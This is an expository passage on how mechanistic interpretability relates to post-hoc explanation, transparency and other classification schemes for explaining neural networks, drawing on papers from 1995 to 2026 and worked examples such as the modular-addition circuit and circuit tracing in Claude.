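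Researchers can test a single word in a description of a model's activations by editing it. Suppose a model is partway through a couplet and the description mentions a planned rhyme on "rabbit". A researcher can change the word to "mouse", rebuild the activations from the edited description and put them back into the original model. If the couplet then ends in "mouse", the word "rabbit" corresponded to something the model was using. Each of the other words in the description would need its own test.

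## Where researchers place reverse engineering, and rival schemes

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's insides after training, through methods such as editing descriptions of its activations, tracing its circuits and decomposing its weights. Researchers disagree about whether it belongs with post-hoc explanation, with transparency or with neither, partly because people use the name in several senses.

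### Four meanings of one name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), most machine-learning research at the time concerned images, and explaining an image classifier usually meant drawing a saliency map. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from saliency mapping. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

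Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term:

- In the narrow technical sense, it means understanding a network through its causal mechanisms.
- In the broad technical sense, it means any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means any research by the community that grew up around the Circuits thread and AI safety.
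- In the broad cultural sense, it means all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The explanation of induction heads is an example of "mechanistic" in the narrow technical sense. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads look for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires explaining the whole causal path from input to output. This explanation would not meet it, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction. A probe that merely finds information in a model's activations is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense.

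The cultural senses of "mechanistic" depend on who did the work. Researchers in language processing had been studying neurons, activations and attention since about 2016. When the Circuits researchers moved from images to language, they often reinvented existing methods without engaging with the people who already used them. Two papers could therefore use the same method while only one was called mechanistic. The label matters for the history of the field, but it cannot determine where a method belongs in Lipton's scheme.

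Which studies count as mechanistic depends heavily on the technical sense used. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on how language models handle syntax and classed 140 as mechanistic because they investigated internal dynamics. Only 19% of studies used interventions, so many of the 140 would not meet the narrow technical definition.

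### Post-hoc, because nobody built the model to be read

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, divide the field into post-hoc analysis, which examines a finished model, and intrinsic interpretability, which builds transparency into the architecture and training. They class sparse autoencoders and causal interventions as post-hoc, alongside LIME. The builders of Steerling-8B also class reverse engineering as post-hoc, because it looks for structure that nothing in training encouraged. A survey by Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise lists methods for examining the inside of a trained network under post-hoc analysis.

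This is right about timing, because the modular-addition network had finished training before Nanda and colleagues explained it. But Lipton also defines post-hoc explanation as information that need not show how the model works, and timing alone does not establish that this part of the definition applies.

Gao, Meng and colleagues give as a further reason that post-hoc methods rely on approximations from outside the model. This describes circuit tracing well, since the graphs for Claude come from a stand-in model and need error terms to match Claude's output. It describes the modular-addition work much less well, because Nanda and colleagues read the network's own weights, and the loss hardly changed when they replaced most of its units with formulas.

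Fan and colleagues argue that every post-hoc interpretation must be somewhat inaccurate, because a fully accurate one would be the original model. Rudin's case against explaining black boxes has a similar premise. But an exact description of a calculation need not repeat it in its original form. For example, the sentence "it doubles its input" can be exactly equivalent to a long list of weights and much easier to read.

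The 2026 survey also gives a test for separating the two groups. A method is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The circuit in the modular-addition network passes this test, since removing its ten patterns made the network perform worse than random guessing. Gao, Meng and colleagues presumably don't mean to call that network intrinsically interpretable, so their classification must depend on whether someone designed the components to be readable.

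Some concept-based models also let information bypass the concepts through a side channel. Gao, Meng and colleagues count these as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity for better performance. Steerling-8B, with its residual, fits this description. Under the survey's scheme, a model can be intrinsically interpretable even if its readable parts miss some of the computation, while an almost complete account of the modular-addition network is still post-hoc.

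Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, also classify reverse engineering as post-hoc, but from a stronger premise. They hold that neural networks are inherently opaque, so any attempt to interpret one must be post-hoc. Yet they say that Lipton's types of post-hoc explanation don't apply to circuit discovery, which aims to interpret what a model has learned and not necessarily to explain particular outputs.

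The premise is too strong, since a person can work through the small diabetes network by hand. The objection to Lipton's types holds for the modular-addition work, which is not a verbal account, a visualisation, a local explanation or an explanation by example. It is less convincing for circuit tracing, because each graph covers a single prompt, much like Lipton's local explanations.

### Transparency, because it looks for the mechanism

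Lipton's own words give some support for classing reverse engineering as transparency. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes transparency as some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. Four years before Olah's posts, it also asked whether interpretability simply meant a "low-level mechanistic understanding" of models. Lipton's concession about post-hoc work on the meaning of weights applies too, because reverse engineering also tries to find what weights mean and usually goes further, to how the parts work together.

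Philosophers of science have studied what it takes to explain a mechanism. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies their account to neural networks. It has two main steps and an optional third:

1. Decomposition divides the system into parts or functions.
2. Localisation matches each function to the part that performs it.
3. Recomposition puts the parts back together in a working model of the whole.

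Rabiza's example is a study of how an image classifier detects curves. OpenAI researchers set out to turn the curve-detecting circuit into an explicit algorithm and then build that algorithm into a new network from scratch. A successful rebuild is good evidence that an explanation omits little that matters.

The modular-addition work fits all three steps. Nanda and colleagues divided the task into stages, matched each stage to part of the network, and tested formulas as replacements for most of the units. Rabiza does not sort this kind of work into Lipton's categories, but an account that meets these requirements explains how a model works, which is what transparency is supposed to provide.

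One difficulty with classifying reverse engineering as transparency is that transparency is a property of a model, whereas reverse engineering is something people do to it. Classifying it this way means either counting failed attempts as transparency or withholding the label until an attempt succeeds. This matters for cases like Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers looked for the model's mechanisms but succeeded for only a minority of the prompts they tried. It seems better to say that reverse engineering can make parts of a model transparent than to call the method a kind of transparency.

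### A category of its own

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) separate mechanistic interpretability from both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. On their account, post-hoc methods explain individual predictions without necessarily revealing the mechanism, while mechanistic work reverse-engineers how a model solves a class of problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly contrasts methods that show which parts of an input mattered with attempts to reconstruct the model's internal algorithms.

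Kadem and Zheng also require causal evidence. They class a picture of which words an attention head attends to as a post-hoc explanation. Earlier studies had found that attention patterns could change dramatically without changing a model's predictions, so a pattern alone does not show what the model relies on. Researchers test whether the model relies on a head by removing it. One group tested each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that most contributed very little.

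Such tests can miss heads that do the same job, because removing only one of them has little effect. Kadem and Zheng recognise this problem, which makes it harder to decide when an explanation counts as mechanistic.

Kadem and Zheng's criteria also give conflicting results for Claude's addition of 36 and 59. Researchers confirmed part of the graph by intervening on Claude, which makes the explanation mechanistic. But the graph covers one prompt, and Kadem and Zheng characterise post-hoc methods as explaining individual predictions. Without the tests, the same graph would have had less claim to be mechanistic, although it would have given the same account of how Claude adds. Whether an explanation counts as mechanistic therefore depends partly on how well it has been confirmed, and not only on what it describes. Kadem and Zheng do say that their categories overlap and that one technique may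 serve different purposes.

### A point between two ends

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) place the approaches on a spectrum from intrinsically interpretable models to post-hoc methods such as saliency maps. They put mechanistic interpretability in between because it studies internal mechanisms, as intrinsic interpretability requires, but leaves the model's design and training alone, as post-hoc methods do. Current methods also approximate faithfulness but do not guarantee it.

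A single scale from intrinsic to post-hoc describes many examples well but can't order all of them. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are closer to the intrinsic end than VPD is, because they were trained to be readable. VPD is applied to an ordinary model after training, but the parts it produces are that model's own weights in another form, whereas some circuits from the sparse models may describe computations the models don't use. VPD could therefore be closer to the intrinsic end in how it describes the computation, though further from it in how the model was trained.

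Gauderis and colleagues' own definition of a good interpretation requires two full explanations that agree, one based on the model's structure and one based on its behaviour, so it is not really a midpoint either. Behaviour alone shows what the model does but not how, and researchers who rely only on structure may give an internal part a label that does not match its function.

They also propose a strict test of detail. Someone who has only the explanation should be able to rebuild each part it covers, so that for every part f

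d(f, rebuilt f) ≤ ε

where d measures the difference between the two and ε is the largest difference the user will tolerate. Suppose a part doubles its input. The explanation "doubles its input" passes with an error of zero. The explanation "increases its input" is true for positive numbers but fails, because a person could rebuild the part as one that adds 1 and get 6 from an input of 5, where the original gives 10. Many published labels for features in language models would have trouble with this test, since a label such as "Texas" does not specify how strongly the feature responds to a given sentence.

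### Two questions behind the four answers

The four placements answer two different questions. One is when and for what purpose people arranged for the explanation: did someone build the model to be read, or did someone study it afterwards? The other is whether the explanation describes the model's own computation. The answers can combine in any way:

| | Describes the computation | Need not describe the computation |
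|---|---|---|
| Model built to be explained | Curves of the pneumonia model | Training passages that Steerling-8B retrieves because they resemble its output |
| Model not built to be explained | Circuit in the modular-addition network | LIME's explanation of a classifier |

Researchers who call reverse engineering post-hoc are comparing the rows of this table, while those who call it transparency are comparing the columns. Researchers who want a separate category have noticed that the modular-addition circuit shares a row with LIME and a column with the pneumonia curves. The spectrum places the circuit midway between LIME and the curves, but it would also have to place Steerling-8B's retrieved passages there, even though they have almost nothing in common with the circuit.

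Some cases fall between the rows or the columns. Weight-sparse transformers were built to be read, but their circuits were readable only after researchers had pruned and interpreted them. Claude's graphs describe some steps of the computation and replace others with error terms. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and one can vary without the other.

Some classifications already separate the questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sorts methods along four dimensions: whether a method observes or intervenes, when in the model's life it applies, how local it is and how much it covers. It lists sparse autoencoders as observational and post-hoc, and activation patching, which replaces activations inside a model, as interventional and post-hoc, using "post-hoc" to refer only to timing. Graichen and colleagues largely followed this scheme for their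 140 papers, and could record that most studied fully trained models without having to decide whether the explanations were faithful. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) had earlier revised Lipton's two categories to connect them, because people can use post-hoc methods at several stages of a model's life.

An explanation's purpose includes its intended audience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places mechanistic work among attempts to interpret black boxes, then separates explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists. Mechanistic interpretability belongs to the second group. A defendant disputing a risk score and a scientist studying how a network generalises may both need a faithful explanation, but a diagram that satisfied the scientist could be useless to the defendant.

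### Opening the network in 1995

Long before Lipton wrote, researchers were classifying methods by whether they used a network's internals. In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed methods for extracting readable rules from trained neural networks. They called a method decompositional if it worked from the network's individual units, and pedagogical if it treated the network as a black box and learned rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods combined the two.

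Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 2, and switches on when the total exceeds 3. One "yes" gives a total of 2 and two give 4. A decompositional method can read the rule from these numbers: the unit switches on when at least two inputs are "yes". A pedagogical method can find the same rule without seeing the weights, by trying all eight combinations of inputs. But it learns only how the inputs relate to the output, so in a network with several layers it could find a rule that gives the correct outputs but differs from how the network computes them.

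All these methods start from a trained network, so the 1995 scheme makes distinctions within what most later surveys call post-hoc. LIME and ProPublica's regression are pedagogical. The modular-addition analysis and VPD are decompositional. Circuit tracing is harder to classify because it looks inside Claude but treats each MLP layer as a black box, training the stand-in to imitate the layer's output without examining its weights. The worry about LIME's imitation of a whole classifier therefore also applies to the stand-in's imitation of each layer.

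Access to the weights does not guarantee a faithful result. Drori's pruning algorithm had full access to a sparse model and still found circuits that the model probably did not use. Andrews and colleagues allowed for this by judging the rules extracted from a network separately on fidelity, meaning how well they matched the network, and on accuracy on new cases.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

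In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

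These definitions do not require the knowledge to come from the system's design, so reverse engineering can provide functional transparency, as it did for the modular-addition network.

Creel's other two kinds cover problems that Lipton's scheme leaves out. The OpenAI researchers who trained weight-sparse transformers found a programming error that made some weights drop to zero too abruptly. Someone who understood the intended training method perfectly could still miss that error without knowing the code. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form, had a problem with a single run. Even a complete, public formula would not have revealed the mistake. He needed the record of that run to find it and the formula to tell whether it mattered.

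### New paradigms built around faithfulness

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues described the intrinsic and post-hoc approaches as paradigms with incompatible beliefs. Followers of the intrinsic approach believe people can explain only models designed for explanation, and that such models can perform as well as any other. Followers of the post-hoc approach believe people can explain black boxes too, though with difficulty, and that black boxes will remain more widely useful. Madsen's group thought neither side had reliably produced faithful explanations, and they proposed three alternatives.

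One approach is to train a model so that a chosen method of explanation becomes faithful to it. In early versions, one network selected the important parts of the input and a second made a prediction from them. This can go wrong if the two networks learn together. For example, if the first network must pick one word from a film review, it might pick the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The second could then predict correctly from the word's position alone, so the word would look like a reason for the prediction when it was only a code for the answer. Training the two networks separately is one remedy.

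Another approach is to build models whose explanations are easy to test. If a word is important, removing it should change the prediction. But an ordinary model's prediction might change merely because the model wasn't trained on text with missing words. Removing words at random during training makes the test fairer, and researchers can then search for the explanation that scores best on it. Steerling-8B's training on masked text gives it a similar advantage.

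The last approach is to have a model explain itself, as language models already do in ordinary sentences. Madsen and colleagues thought this could be dangerous because the explanations are convincing and nobody knew how to make them faithful. Later research has made some progress, for instance by training models to predict the results of real interventions on their own activations.

The three proposals weaken the usual link between designing a model for explanation and restricting its form by showing that an unrestricted architecture can still be trained with explanation in mind. They are less helpful for classifying reverse engineering. Madsen and colleagues mention it as an emerging field that helps researchers understand models' limits, but they leave it out of their comparison of paradigms.

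### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also treat mechanistic interpretability as a third variety, but they define it by the explanations it produces. An explanation must meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the explanation must do | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
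| Model-level | Explain the network itself, not a larger system that uses it | Reading a chain of thought |
| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the model | An account of grokking based on a hypothetical measure of circuits' efficiency |
| Causal-mechanistic | Follow the causes step by step from start to finish, without gaps | A correlation between an activation and a concept |
| Falsifiable | Make predictions that could turn out wrong | A story that fits any result |

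Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the first condition to set the field's boundary, not to dismiss the work it excludes, and they attribute that boundary partly to the field's history. Reading a chain of thought may be useful, but it is excluded because the text comes from the whole system and not from the network alone.

Their main addition is a definition of explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose a model adds two numbers and doubles the sum, but the explanation describes it as doubling each number and then adding. Both give 16 for 3 and 5, and they agree on every other pair. But the model's intermediate value is 8, whereas the explanation's are 6 and 10, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful but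 wrong about how the model works.

This definition identifies what a stand-in such as LIME leaves unchecked, and it also helps clarify simulatability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has one trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculation for a given input. The record is exact and amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output, but for a large network it is far too long for anyone to learn from. A model is simulatable in Lipton's sense if its complete record is short enough for a person to work through.

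The requirement that explanations match a model's layers is open to objection. Gauderis and colleagues argue that layers are partly an implementation choice, since engineers can sometimes merge several layers into one or spread one layer's work over several. An explanation could then describe the right steps without matching the layers one by one. But dropping the requirement makes it harder to criticise Claude's stand-in for replacing a chain of features across layers with a few early ones.

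Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the modular-addition work as an example of explanatory faithfulness. But the original account left the layer of units as a black box, a gap that the causal condition rules out. If even their example met the conditions only partly, it would be more accurate to treat them as a matter of degree. Circuit tracing would then qualify to a lesser extent, because it has gaps wherever the result depends on attention or an error term.

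They also argue that each trained network has a unique ideal explanation that researchers can discover. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and the results of interventions, its success would be miraculous unless it were approximately true. This is a good reason to believe a well-tested explanation, but a weaker reason to expect only one. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two groups who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid.

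They respond with a list of qualities for choosing between such explanations. For example, they prefer explanations that are simple, predict new observations and are hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. The compact proofs that Gross and colleagues used to measure understanding do comparatively well by these standards.

### Whether anyone needs a single definition

Some philosophers think the search for the correct definition is a mistake. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that this matters less than it seems. People who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as assurance that a prediction is justified, a way to detect discrimination, or help when an algorithm disagrees with another source. Interpretability is one means to these ends, and treating it as an end can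 hide other means. ProPublica, for example, needed only records to find a racial difference in COMPAS scores. The EU court's ruling on credit scores also starts from a purpose, the customer's ability to challenge the decision.

In a related argument, Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders may split one feature into several when researchers give them more capacity, and many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. But a biologist can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that make it fire. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is better depends on what the biologist wants to know. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar remark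 by Dmitry Vaintrob, that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

One reply to Krishnan is that other means can miss problems nobody has thought of. Madsen and colleagues observe that a fairness measure covers only the attributes someone has decided to measure. They cite an investigation of automated hiring that described a hospital that needed people to enter patient data but accepted only candidates with programming experience. Another system rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing. No standard test for racial or gender bias would look for either requirement, but someone who could see what the system relied on might notice it at once. Researchers found the asthma rule in much the same way. Once people know what to look for, they can measure it without an explanation, so measurement and explanation work best together.

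The reply to Williams and colleagues is that descriptions at different levels can all be true, but rival descriptions at the same level may not be. An account of ion channels does not contradict an account of neurons. But if one researcher says that a network doubles two numbers before adding them and another says that it adds them first, at least one is wrong about that network, even if both accounts predict its output well. Researchers who allow many definitions of interpretability still need to check whether a particular explanation is faithful.
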